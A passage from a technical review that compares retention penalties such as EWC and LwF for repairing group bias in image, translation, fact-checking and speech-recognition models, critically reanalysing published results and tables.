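| GroupDRO | 98.6 / 82.6 | 95.8 / 72.1 | 81.3 / 73.6 |
| GroupDRO + LwF | 99.0 / 81.6 | 96.5 / 72.4 | 83.6 / 73.0 |
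| GroupDRO + EWC | 99.0 / 81.2 | 95.9 / 75.2 | 81.8 / 71.7 |

The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points for the best group and from 0.4 to 3.3 for the worst. If two methods have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference between their five-run averages is √((s₁² + s₂²)/5). With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points for each method, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so a difference of less than 2 points could easily be due to chance.

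### Waterbirds: a trade between groups

On Waterbirds, resampling raises worst-group accuracy by nearly 13 points but lowers accuracy on landbirds on land by 4.6 points. Adding LwF recovers 4.4 of those points but lowers accuracy on waterbirds on land by 6.0 points. Both changes are several times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be noise. Adding EWC instead recovers the same amount but lowers accuracy on waterbirds on land by 7.0 points.

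Adding LwF also shrinks the gain for the other disadvantaged group, landbirds on water. Resampling alone raises its accuracy from 79.6% to 87.3%, but resampling with LwF raises it only to 81.4%. With EWC instead of LwF, it reaches 85.3%.

A developer could get most of that retention by switching to GroupDRO with no penalty. Compared with resampling plus LwF, GroupDRO scores 0.7 points lower on landbirds on land but 3.1 points higher on waterbirds on land. Adding either penalty to GroupDRO gains 0.4 points on the best group and loses at least 1.0 on the worst. Each penalty lowers the mean accuracy over the four groups with either repair loss, so in this experiment the penalties change the compromise between groups without improving the repair overall.

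That compromise could still be worthwhile if landbirds on land are very common. If the groups appeared in the same proportions as in the training set, adding LwF to resampling would, per 1,000 photographs, prevent about 40 errors in the two advantaged groups and add about 3 in the other two. With equal numbers from each group, it would add errors overall.

The unpenalised baselines were also weak. Mansilla and colleagues got 82.6% worst-group accuracy from GroupDRO, nearly 9 points below the 2019 result. They used weight decay at its usual strength, which Sagawa and colleagues had already found too low for GroupDRO.

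The better-tuned version did worse on landbirds on land, though. Its average accuracy was 93.5% on a test set weighted like the training data, and every group scored at least 91.4%, so landbirds on land can't have scored above about 94.3%. Mansilla and colleagues' GroupDRO kept 98.6% on that group without a retention penalty. A penalty might be more useful with the better-tuned version, but they didn't test that combination.

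### CelebA: better retention at no visible cost

The CelebA networks classify people by whether they have blond hair. The data contains few blond men, and networks trained in the ordinary way misclassify more than half of them.

Here the penalties seem to have improved retention without the same trade-off, since worst-group accuracy didn't fall in any of the four combinations. They may also have helped blond men slightly. Adding EWC to resampling raises accuracy on non-blond men from 92.9% to 93.6% and on blond men from 80.1% to 82.2%. The 0.7-point gain is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, but the 2.1-point gain is less than two. LwF recovers more accuracy on non-blond men (1.4 points) and leaves accuracy on blond men about the same.

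But these methods prevented only a little of the accuracy loss caused by the repair. Accuracy on non-blond men still falls from 99.3% to 93.6% with resampling and EWC. Accuracy on non-blond women falls from 95.7% to 90.9% with resampling alone, and to 90.4% with EWC added. Overall, this repair adds about 34 errors per 1,000 test photographs, even though accuracy on blond men rises by 36 points.

Some of this may not be forgetting. Resampling makes half of the training examples blond, compared with 15% in the original data, which pushes the network toward answering "blond" more often. That would explain why accuracy rises for both blond groups and falls for both non-blond ones. If the penalties had only made the network less likely to answer "blond", errors on blond men should have increased as accuracy recovered for non-blond men. They didn't, so the penalties probably did something more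 useful than shift the decision threshold.

Even so, BM-CL didn't beat a well-tuned repair loss. On the same task, GroupDRO (Sagawa et al., 2019) reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy, with 92.9% average accuracy. BM-CL's best worst-group accuracy was 82.2%, with 92.1% overall.

### CheXpert: the best case for LwF

The task on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, was to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Mansilla and colleagues divided the images into six groups by age and diagnosis, and no patient appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

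The errors suggest that the network uses age as a cue. After ordinary training, it correctly classifies 84.1% of patients under 40 who have no effusion but only 67.5% of those who have one. Among patients over 65, it does better on those with an effusion (77.3%) than on those without (70.9%).

GroupDRO finds more effusions in the young but clears fewer healthy young patients. Adding LwF makes up most of that loss:

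| Patients | Ordinary | GroupDRO | GroupDRO + LwF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, no effusion | 84.1 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| Young, effusion | 67.5 | 73.0 | 72.4 |
| Middle-aged, no effusion | 78.2 | 77.5 | 78.4 |
| Middle-aged, effusion | 75.2 | 76.7 | 77.5 |
| Old, no effusion | 70.9 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| Old, effusion | 77.3 | 75.6 | 77.2 |

Compared with ordinary training, two groups lose at most half a point of accuracy, well within the spread between runs, and the other four gain between 0.2 and 4.9 points. Overall accuracy rises from 76.0% to 77.2%, which is also higher than GroupDRO's 76.4%. Resampling with LwF does about as well.

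EWC helped little here. It gained 0.5 points on the best group with either repair loss, which is within the noise, and with GroupDRO it lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points, more than three standard errors. One possible reason is that EWC protects confident predictions only weakly, as Liu and Chang describe. But I would expect that problem to be worse on Waterbirds, where the network is right 99.5% of the time on its best group, yet EWC retained as much as LwF there. LwF may instead have had an extra advantage on the X-rays, because the old model's probabilities reflect uncertainty about ambiguous images and the hard labels don't. That would also fit LwF's higher overall accuracy.

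### What "no levelling down" means here

Mansilla and colleagues conclude that BM-CL consistently prevents losses for advantaged groups. Their results support this for LwF on CheXpert and nearly support it on Waterbirds. But on CelebA, the best group lost between 2.8 and 5.7 points in every version of BM-CL. A safer conclusion is that the penalties usually reduced the damage the repair loss caused.

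Their measure of levelling down also covers only one advantaged group per dataset, the one that ordinary training serves best, so it misses the 5-point loss for non-blond women on CelebA. Unchanged accuracy can also hide negative flips.

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down results from an equality condition, but neither resampling nor GroupDRO imposes one. The losses in these experiments are side effects of favouring other groups. Some may be unavoidable, and we shouldn't expect a retention penalty to remove those.

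### Training on one demographic group at a time

An earlier study comes closer to a repair without the old data. Churamani, Kara and Gunes (2021), in *Domain-Incremental Continual Learning for Mitigating Bias*, trained a small image network on one demographic group after another. The network's main task was to sort about 15,000 photographs of faces into seven expressions, such as happy, afraid and neutral. It learned from men and then women in the gender experiments, and from Caucasian, then African-American, then Asian faces in the race experiments.

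They tested EWC and several related methods, but not LwF. One of these, synaptic intelligence, estimates each weight's importance during training instead of afterwards. They also tried the simple alternative of storing some of the earlier photographs and filling half of each training batch with them. They measured fairness by dividing the lowest group accuracy by the highest, so 1 means all groups have equal accuracy.

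The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, for training that included mirrored copies of the photographs.

| Training | Men | Women | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, men then women | 59.6 | 73.0 | 0.816 |
| Men and women mixed | 72.4 | 75.9 | 0.954 |
| EWC | 73.5 | 74.8 | 0.983 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 73.9 | 73.9 | 0.999 |
| Stored examples | 73.8 | 79.9 | 0.923 |

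With EWC, accuracy on men, the group the network learned first, was about 14 points higher than with plain fine-tuning. Accuracy on women, the new group, was also about 2 points higher, so EWC did not preserve accuracy on men by preventing the network from learning the new group.

However, the fairness score is misleading. It ranks synaptic intelligence first and stored examples below every other method except plain fine-tuning. Stored examples are as accurate as synaptic intelligence on men and 6 points more accurate on women. A developer who chose synaptic intelligence for its fairness score would lose accuracy on women without gaining any on men.

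Churamani and colleagues found a similar problem in a harder task, detecting 12 facial muscle movements in video frames of 41 people. The fairness score across four racial groups was 0.943 with EWC and 0.901 with mixed training. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 72.1% for Black participants but fell from 77.7% to 73.8% for Latino participants. Storing examples did better than EWC on all three measures, with a fairness score of 0.974 and accuracy of 76.3% for Black participants and 76.4% for Latino participants.

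In *Towards Fair Affective Robotics*, a shorter paper on the same experiments, Kara, Churamani and Gunes (2021) attribute that result to a memory-intensive process of storing and replaying old data. The need to store data is a fair objection if storage is scarce or the law forbids keeping the photographs. Otherwise, the results support keeping some of them.

The size of EWC's benefit is uncertain for two reasons. On race, plain fine-tuning left the network more accurate on all three groups than mixed training did (75.8% against 74.3% for Caucasian faces, which it learned first). There was apparently little forgetting for EWC to prevent, so its higher scores there need another explanation. Training on groups in sequence also differs from repairing a model that has already learned every group but is less accurate on some. Churamani and colleagues report that changing the order of the groups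 made no significant difference.

### New scanners and hospitals

A group can also be the images from one scanner or hospital. Hospitals can't freely share patients' images, so in medicine there is often a good reason not to mix in the old data. In *Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) studied a ResNet-50 that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. They trained it on images from one scanner and fine-tuned it on images from another. In a separate experiment, they trained on images from a trial with 33 institutions and fine-tuned on images from a single hospital.

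Ordinary EWC failed in both cases. The problem was batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network using their mean and standard deviation. During training, the network calculates these from the current batch of images and keeps running averages to use afterwards. Fine-tuning on a new scanner replaces the old averages with ones that suit the new images. EWC can't prevent this because its penalty covers only the trained weights, not the running averages.

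Gupta and colleagues therefore kept the old averages fixed during and after fine-tuning, and used EWC for the weights. They measured performance by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the radiologists and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Each table cell gives the old site's score, then the new site's.

| Training | Scanner A → scanner B | 33 institutions → one hospital |
|---|---|---|
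| Old and new data together | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
| Fixed averages + EWC, best λ | 0.60 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.62 |
| Fixed averages + EWC, λ = 100,000 | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.23 |

At its best setting, the combination kept most of the old performance while learning the new data fairly well. Gupta and colleagues say that it completely mitigates forgetting, but this overstates the result for the scanners, where the old score was 0.07 lower than with joint training. A very strong penalty fully preserved performance on the old scanner, but the network then performed poorly on the new one. The best λ was 0.005 for the scanners and 1 for the hospitals, a 200-fold difference between two versions of the same task.

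Synaptic intelligence had the highest fairness score on facial expressions, but in the hospital experiment, agreement at the original institutions fell to −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Adjusting the penalty strength didn't help. Good results on small face images evidently don't guarantee good results with a deeper network and medical data.

The network forgot less when the order was reversed, so that it trained first on the single hospital and then on the 33 institutions. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the network learned features from the larger, more varied dataset that also worked at the hospital. Repairs usually go in the harder direction, from a broad dataset to a narrow one.

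BM-CL's networks also use batch normalisation, but their running averages still reflect every group because all the groups stay in the training set. A developer who fine-tunes such a network on corrective data alone should consider freezing the averages, and should at least compare accuracy with the old and new averages.

### Protecting a model from before the biased training

EWC can also keep a network close to a model that never learned the biased task. Ovsianas, Ramapuram and colleagues (2022), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Improves the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Methods under Transfer*, started with networks trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. Such a network can't have learned a false link between a label and another feature, such as a background, so they hoped that keeping it close to its starting weights would limit how strongly it learned these links from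 Waterbirds or CelebA.

The researchers computed the Fisher values from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and then trained on the ordinary average loss. They used no group labels, even to choose the settings. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. The vision transformer is a newer type of image network than ResNet-50.

| Network and dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Uniform penalty | EWC |
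|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Waterbirds | 70.5 | 72.4 | 75.4 |
| Vision transformer, CelebA | 41.2 | 38.9 | 43.2 |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 62.6 | 39.8 | 60.9 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 40.6 | 38.2 | 41.9 |

Only the 4.9-point gain for the vision transformer on Waterbirds is clearly larger than the noise. The two CelebA gains are small, and EWC did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. The uniform penalty performed very badly there, so the Fisher values clearly helped. But on CelebA, EWC still misclassified more than half of the worst group, whereas BM-CL's repair losses raised accuracy on blond men to between 72% and 82%. Staying close to an unbiased starting point does not replace training on the group that needs help. Ovsianas and colleagues give no accuracies for the advantaged groups, so we don't know whether the Waterbirds gain came with lower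 accuracy for them.

They also found a weakness in the Fisher values themselves. Many weights in the vision transformer had values near 10⁻³⁰ or exactly zero, so EWC let them move freely however large λ was. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, even a very strong EWC penalty kept only about 73% accuracy on ImageNet, while a uniform penalty could keep the full 77%. Blending in a little of the average Fisher value fixed this:

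$$F_i^{\text{adjusted}} = (1 - \alpha) F_i + \alpha \bar{F}$$

Here F̄ is the mean over all weights, and α can be as small as 0.001. The adjustment improved the trade-off between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it didn't reliably help the worst groups. On Waterbirds, the vision transformer scored 71.0% with it and 75.4% without it.

The choice of model to protect matters because these penalties can preserve biases along with skills. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on a biased task and then on an unbiased one. In one experiment, the first task linked certain classes with colour images and others with greyscale ones. They measured how often a correct answer on the second task became wrong when only the colour changed. Networks that had started with the biased task relied more on colour, even though colour did not predict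 the class in the second task. Methods for reducing forgetting, including EWC and LwF, mostly increased this reliance, and the effect grew as they put more weight on retention.

On CelebA, plain fine-tuning removed the earlier bias, but the retention methods tended to keep it. BM-CL adds a repair loss that works against the shortcut, which reduces the risk of keeping the bias but doesn't remove it. Lee and colleagues got some of the benefit of both fine-tuning and retention by retraining only the last layer at the end, on a small stored set with equal numbers of examples from every combination of group and class. This always reduced the bias, with at most a slight loss of accuracy.

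## Repairing translation, text and speech models with corrective data

BM-CL could train on all the original data. Three studies from 2020 to 2022, on translation, fact-checking and speech recognition, relied much more on the EWC penalty. They fine-tuned on corrective data alone and used the penalty in place of the old data. None of them tested LwF.

### Gender errors in translation

The English word "doctor" has no gender, but a German translation has to use either *Arzt* (male) or *Ärztin* (female). A pronoun elsewhere in the sentence often shows which is correct, but translation systems still get it wrong. Saunders and Byrne gave their German system the sentence "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty". It translated "developer" as a masculine noun and changed "she" to "he" to match.

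For corrective data, they put each of 194 professions into the sentence "The … finished his work" and again with "her", which made 388 simple sentences. They translated these by machine and checked the results by hand. Fine-tuning on this data took minutes on a single graphics card.

Treating bias this way makes it a case of domain adaptation, which Saunders (2021), in *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, defines broadly as improving an existing system on an identifiable kind of sentence without retraining it from scratch.

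The test was WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences that each mention two people and use a pronoun for one of them. A program checks whether the translation gives that person the right grammatical gender. The corrective sentences mention only one person, so a model can't pass by memorising the template. Memorising job titles doesn't seem to explain the improvement either, because German accuracy still rose from 60.1% to 71.2% when Saunders and Byrne removed every profession that appears in WinoMT from the corrective data.

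BLEU measures general translation quality by scoring, from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Each cell below gives BLEU on general text, then WinoMT accuracy in per cent.

| Method | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 42.7 / 60.1 | 27.8 / 49.6 | 23.8 / 51.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning to convergence | 36.5 / 85.3 | 25.3 / 72.4 | 22.5 / 72.6 |
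| Plain fine-tuning, stopped early | 40.8 / 78.3 | 26.7 / 68.6 | 22.9 / 65.7 |
| EWC | 42.2 / 74.2 | 27.2 / 67.8 | 23.3 / 65.2 |
| Lattice rescoring | 42.5 / 81.7 | 27.7 / 68.4 | 23.6 / 63.8 |

In German, EWC avoided 92% of the BLEU loss that came with training to convergence, but it lost 44% of the accuracy gain. This comparison favors EWC a little, because few developers would let a model lose six BLEU points before stopping. A fairer comparison is with the run that stopped once BLEU on validation data had fallen by 5%, which needs no Fisher values. EWC does fairly clearly better than that run in Spanish and Hebrew, where it roughly halves the BLEU loss and lowers accuracy by less than one point. In German it loses 0.5 BLEU points instead of 1.9, but its accuracy is 4 points lower, and stopping even earlier might have given the same result. Saunders and Byrne report only one stopping point,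 so we can't check this from their results. They also tuned the penalty partly on WinoMT accuracy, which may make EWC's result slightly optimistic.

WinoMT accuracy combines results for men and women. Saunders and Byrne don't report them separately, but they do give the ratio of masculine to feminine translations, which allows a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that half the sentences are about women and that every translation is clearly masculine or feminine. Let m and f be the accuracy on men and on women. The old German model averages 60.1%, so m + f is 1.202. It produces 3.4 masculine translations for every feminine one, so m − f is about 0.545. Accuracy was therefore about 87% for men and 33% for women. The same calculation gives 83% for men and 88% for women after training to convergence, and 86% and 63% with EWC.

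The full repair lowered men's accuracy by about 4 points and raised women's by about 55. EWC preserved the men's accuracy, but it also preserved many of the model's errors on women.

The old Spanish model translated about six people as men for every one it translated as a woman. It was therefore right about half the time on both stereotypical cases (such as male doctors) and anti-stereotypical ones (such as female doctors), and the gap in accuracy of only 2.0 points between them made it look fairer than it was.

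### Letting the repaired model decide only the gender

Lattice rescoring, the last row of the table, is Saunders and Byrne's other way to avoid forgetting. It uses both models at translation time:

1. The old model translates the sentence as usual.
2. A program lists every version of that translation that differs only in the gender of its words. "Der Arzt" yields "die Ärztin", along with some ungrammatical mixtures. The lattice is a compact graph that stores all these versions.
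3. The repaired model scores each version against the English sentence, and the system outputs the most probable one.

Formally, if x is the English sentence and V(x) is the set of versions from step 2, the output is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in V(x)} \; p_{\text{repaired}}(y \mid x)$$

Every candidate translation has the old model's general wording, so the repaired model can't damage it. The repaired model's forgetting therefore hardly matters, and the model trained to convergence worked best, even though it had forgotten the most. In German, combining the two models kept about 86% of the accuracy gain and lost only 0.2 BLEU points, which makes EWC look poor by comparison.

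The technique also works on systems that the developer can't retrain. Saunders and Byrne applied it to the German output of four commercial services, using translations that other researchers had collected in 2019. Accuracy rose from 48.6% to 78.4% for SYSTRAN, from 59.4% to 80.0% for Google, from 62.4% to 81.8% for Amazon and from 74.1% to 82.0% for Microsoft.

The method changes only grammatical gender, so it can't fix a translation where the old model picked the wrong noun. Saunders and Byrne think this is why it kept only 58% of the gain in Hebrew, where the old model was trained on just 185,000 sentence pairs. EWC did slightly better there. The developer also has to run two models and build a list of inflected forms for each language. Most importantly, the errors must be confined to a small, identifiable part of the output. A bird classifier outputs only a label, so there is no other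 part of the old model's output to preserve.

### A few hundred old sentences

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023) tried something simpler than either method. To the same 388 sentences, they added random sentence pairs from the original training data, 200 for Spanish and 500 each for French and Italian. The original corpora contained between 35 million and 135 million pairs.

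They also built more natural corrective data from training sentences about a person's job, adding a copy of each with the gender reversed. The table gives BLEU averaged over each language's test sets, then WinoMT accuracy.

| Fine-tuning data | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (old model) | 36.4 / 55.8 | 35.0 / 53.5 | 34.7 / 41.2 |
| 388 template sentences | 35.9 / 76.8 | 34.0 / 78.2 | 34.0 / 56.8 |
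| Template + random old pairs | 36.3 / 75.9 | 34.6 / 72.2 | 34.9 / 55.8 |
| Gender-swapped real sentences | 36.3 / 77.2 | 34.9 / 70.6 | 34.6 / 57.3 |

The random pairs recovered all of the lost BLEU in Italian, most of it in Spanish and about 60% in French. They lowered accuracy by about one point in Spanish and Italian and by six in French. Naik and colleagues didn't run EWC on these models, so the results can't be compared with it directly. Still, a developer with enough old data to compute Fisher values can probably keep 500 sentences.

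In the last row, real Spanish and Italian sentences with the gender swapped matched or beat the template on accuracy, with little forgetting and no penalty. Saunders and Byrne had also tried gender-swapping, but their best version raised German accuracy only from 60.1% to 64.0%. The difference probably comes from how the translations were produced. Saunders and Byrne swapped the English words and let the old, biased model translate the result. Naik and colleagues edited the foreign sentence directly, using a grammar model to find every word that had to change. They also tested the translation route and found it worse, possibly because the translating model had the bias they were trying to remove.

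Corrective data that resemble the original data seem to cause much less forgetting, so they are worth trying before adding a penalty. However, producing them takes more work than filling in a template 388 times.

### Fact-checkers that ignore the evidence

Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, repaired models that had learned a shortcut from their dataset. This is dataset bias rather than a demographic disparity, since the models don't perform worse for one group of people than for another. The study is relevant because the repair works the same way and its baselines are better than those of most studies of demographic disparities.

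The task is fact-checking on FEVER, the dataset that Kruengkrai and Yamagishi also used. Given a claim and a passage from Wikipedia as evidence, the model answers "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The people who wrote the claims left clues to the answer in the wording. A RoBERTa model (a relative of BERT) that saw only the claims got 61.5% right, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. With the evidence as well, it got 88.9%.

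The corrective data came from a set of 1,420 examples that other researchers had written to remove the clues. Each claim appears once with a passage that supports it and once with a passage that refutes it, so the claim alone doesn't help predict the label. Thorne and Vlachos fine-tuned on about 700 of these examples and tested on the rest. They estimated the Fisher values from 2,000 original examples, which took 25 seconds for BERT. They set λ to 10 million, mostly because the Fisher values of such models are tiny.

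The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | BERT, original | BERT, corrective | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, corrective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 86.9 | 74.8 | 88.1 | 78.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 78.8 | 87.1 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| Uniform penalty | 79.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 91.0 |
| EWC | 82.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 89.6 |
| Retraining on merged data | 86.9 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 87.0 |

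With BERT, plain fine-tuning lost 8.1 points on the original test and gained 12.3 on the corrective one. EWC reduced the loss by 3.4 points and the gain by 2.0. Thorne and Vlachos also ran both methods at many learning rates, and EWC at many penalty strengths. For the same corrective accuracy, EWC kept more of the original accuracy. This is better evidence than a single pair of scores, which could just mean that EWC trained the model less. The German translation results lack this comparison.

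EWC might have retained even more if Thorne and Vlachos had considered retention when choosing λ. They used cross-validation on the corrective data alone and picked the value with the highest corrective accuracy.

The merged baseline, trained from scratch on the original training set plus the 700 examples, complicates the case for EWC. Its original accuracy didn't fall. It achieved only about a third of the gain from plain fine-tuning with BERT, but about two thirds with RoBERTa. I suspect most developers would prefer the merged RoBERTa model to the EWC one, since it is 3.0 points better on the original test and 2.6 worse on the corrective one.

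Thorne and Vlachos attribute the weak repair to dilution, because the corrective examples make up less than 1% of the merged data. They didn't try the obvious remedy of repeating those examples, as resampling does with rare groups. So the study shows that EWC beats fine-tuning without any old data, but not that it beats fine-tuning on a sensible mixture of old and corrective data.

### When all the corrective examples have the same label

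Thorne and Vlachos think the fact-checking models forgot so much after seeing only 700 examples because of the labels. Every corrective example is labelled either "supported" or "refuted", so the new training never rewards the answer "not enough information".

They show an extreme version of this with MultiNLI (the MNLI dataset from earlier), whose three labels are entailment, contradiction and neither. Models do badly when the two sentences in a pair differ by an antonym, so there is a training set of such pairs, all of them contradictions. After plain fine-tuning on this set, an older network called ESIM labeled every pair a contradiction, and its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI fell to just above chance.

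The output layer has one adjustable number per label, the bias, which it adds to that label's logit whatever the input. When every example is a contradiction, every gradient step pushes the bias for "contradiction" up. Suppose the old model gives an ordinary entailment pair a probability of 0.8 for "entailment" and 0.1 for each of the other labels. Raising the bias for "contradiction" by 3 multiplies that label's share by about 20, and after rescaling its probability is 0.69, so the model now mislabels the pair. The same change fixes an antonym pair that started with 0.1 on the right label, even though the model has learned nothing about antonyms.

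The antonym test can't detect the collapse either, because its examples are also all contradictions and a model that always answers "contradiction" scores 100%. The collapse shows up only on the ordinary test.

With a suitable λ, EWC reached near-perfect accuracy on antonyms with a smaller drop in MultiNLI accuracy than plain fine-tuning. This makes sense because the bias term affects every prediction on the retention data, so its Fisher value should be fairly high. Another special set, on numerical reasoning, had less lopsided labels, and training on it reduced MultiNLI accuracy less. Accuracy fell from 77.9% to 75.4% with plain fine-tuning and to 76.8% with EWC, though EWC needed more examples to learn the new skill.

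The developer created this problem by choosing the data, so including examples with the other labels is a simpler solution than adding a penalty. Saunders and Byrne designed their sentences to have one "his" for every "her". A set with only the "her" sentences might well have taught the model to translate everyone as a woman.

### Speech recognition across 126 regions

Speech recognisers make more mistakes for some speakers than for others, and developers often don't know who those speakers are. In 2022, Trinh, Ghahremani and colleagues at Amazon grouped speakers by location instead, in *Reducing Geographic Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition via Elastic Weight Consolidation*. They worked on a commercial voice assistant and measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

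To find the regions, their algorithm starts with all the devices on the map and tries splitting them in half at the median longitude and, separately, at the median latitude. It keeps the split that produces the bigger difference in error rate between the two halves, then does the same to each half, stopping before any region would have fewer than 1,500 devices. This gave 126 US regions.

This method is appealing because nobody has to record a speaker's race, age or accent. But people in the same region don't all speak alike, so a region with an average error rate can contain a minority for whom the recogniser works very badly, and this method won't detect them.

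Trinh and colleagues trained the old model on 10,000 hours of randomly chosen speech. The corrective data were another 10,000 hours from the 35 regions with the highest error rates, far more data than 388 sentences. The table shows the percentage change in each measure relative to the old model, so −3.2 in the first column means the highest regional error rate fell by 3.2% of its previous value.

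| Method | Worst region's error | Overall error | Variance between regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, targeted data | −2.9 | −1.1 | −5.3 |
| EWC, targeted data | −3.2 | −1.3 | −7.9 |
| Retraining, old + targeted data | −2.3 | −1.0 | −5.3 |
| Retraining, old + random data | −0.9 | −2.1 | −12.3 |

EWC has the best result for the worst region, but its margin over plain fine-tuning is tiny. The test set has 125 hours of speech, about one hour per region. An hour of continuous talk is roughly 9,000 words. If the recogniser got 10% of them wrong, it would make 900 errors, and the 0.3-point difference between the two methods would be about three words. Trinh and colleagues don't report the spread between training runs, so there is no good reason to think the difference is real.

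Another result suggests that these numbers are noisy. Trinh and colleagues treat retraining on the old and targeted data together as an upper bound on what fine-tuning could achieve, but both plain fine-tuning and EWC beat it, on the worst region and overall.

Here too, plain fine-tuning lowered the overall error rate, so there was no visible forgetting for EWC to prevent, at least on average. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to the small learning rate and to the old training data, which already included the high-error regions. Freezing parts of the network, a cruder way to limit forgetting, hindered the repair, and the worst region improved by only 1.3% to 2.5% when it was used.

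They set λ to 1 and didn't tune it because of limited time and the size of the training set. They say this gives the two losses equal influence, but that depends on the Fisher values. The penalty could have been so weak that the EWC run was effectively plain fine-tuning with slightly different random variation. In that case, the results would look much the same.

This study suggests that extra data from badly served regions helps a bit, with or without EWC. It is weaker evidence that EWC itself reduces disparities in speech recognition, though people sometimes cite it for that.

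### Targeted data or just more data?

The last row of the table is a control, in which Trinh and colleagues added 10,000 hours of randomly chosen speech instead of targeted speech. They compare it with EWC, but those two runs differ in training method as well as data. Comparing the two retraining runs is cleaner because they differ only in the data.

Targeted speech improved the worst region more (2.3% against 0.9%), but random speech helped users overall about twice as much and reduced the variance in error between regions far more. With random data, the average regional error fell by 2.3%, which would have reduced the variance by about 4.5% if every region had improved in proportion. The variance actually fell by 12.3%, so the regions' error rates moved closer together than the overall improvement alone would explain.

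A developer would therefore choose random data to narrow the spread between regions and targeted data to improve results for the worst region. Some of the random data's success may come from the 2,800 hours it shared with the targeted set. The missing experiment is fine-tuning on the random speech, with and without EWC.

More recent results also favour broader training data. *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper* (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's Whisper recogniser for groups such as native children, non-native adults and the elderly. Training on all groups together helped each group at least as much as training on that group alone. Even training on a single group moderately helped the others, so forgetting isn't inevitable.

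*PAREDA* (2026), a study of accents in research discussions, found that the smaller Whisper models generally did worse after tuning on one accent than after tuning on all. For example, the smallest model's error rate on Indian-accented speech was 12.6% after training on that accent alone and 11.9% with every accent. In both studies, the broad dataset included the targeted one and was larger, so neither is as strict a test as Trinh and colleagues' control. Still, the practical advice is to collect speech from several groups when possible.

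### Accents and dialects since 2025

Later work puts EWC in settings where forgetting is a real problem. Three studies started with a recogniser that did well on standard speech and badly on a particular kind of speaker:

- Kordt, Pekarek Rosin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hear Hesitation*, adapted a small Whisper model to Malaysian students speaking English as a second language.
- Chauhan, Solanki and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Reality Gap*, adapted a Hindi model to calls from rural areas to health and farming helplines.
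- Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Continual Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition*, adapted a multilingual model to Flemish and then to strongly dialectal Flemish.

Each cell gives the word error rate on the new speech, then on standard speech (English audiobooks, Hindi read aloud and ordinary English, respectively). Lower is better. Replay mixes stored examples into the new training, and averaging blends the old and new weights after training. The Hindi and Flemish studies used LoRA for the methods shown.

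| Method | Malaysian English | Rural Hindi | Dialectal Flemish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 16.0 / 3.5 | 41.7 / 11.6 | 86.0 / 13.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 12.2 / 5.1 | 35.0 / 17.4 | 29.9 / 90.5 |
| EWC | 10.3 / 4.4 | 34.6 / 16.4 | 43.7 / 30.7 |
| Replay | 12.5 / 4.6 | 34.1 / 14.3 | – |
| Averaging | 9.6 / 3.4 | – | 57.1 / 17.3 |

EWC forgot less than plain fine-tuning in all three, so it does work on speech. But it was never the best method for retention.

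In the Malaysian English case, EWC beat plain fine-tuning on both kinds of speech, but it was much worse at writing the special markers that Kordt and colleagues wanted for hesitations such as "um" and for repeated words. On a scale where 1 is perfect, plain fine-tuning scored 0.73 for these markers and EWC scored 0.21. Averaging had the lowest error rates but produced no markers. EWC and averaging were good at adjusting existing behaviour but bad at adding new behaviour, which fits the earlier warning about repairs that need the weights EWC protects.

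In the Hindi study, replay caused about half as much forgetting as plain fine-tuning and also learned the new speech slightly better. EWC reduced forgetting by only 18%, and its results varied far more between runs than those of any other method. The training setup may be partly responsible. Chauhan and colleagues trained on the calls in 19 batches, tied the weights to their values after the previous batch, and estimated each weight's importance from the calls themselves. That mostly protects what the model learned from earlier calls, rather than the standard Hindi it needed to retain. Raising λ from 10 to 1,000 stopped the model from learning at all. Combining EWC with replay gave the least forgetting (14.2% on read Hindi), with slightly worse results on the calls (34.7%).

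The Flemish results show the trade-off most starkly. With plain fine-tuning, the model learned the dialect but lost almost all of its English. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme prefer averaging and their own related method because both give a lower error rate averaged over five kinds of speech, only one of which is the dialect. A developer repairing dialect recognition might not accept an error rate of 57% when EWC gets 44%, though neither is usable. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme took λ from an earlier paper, so a better setting for EWC may exist.

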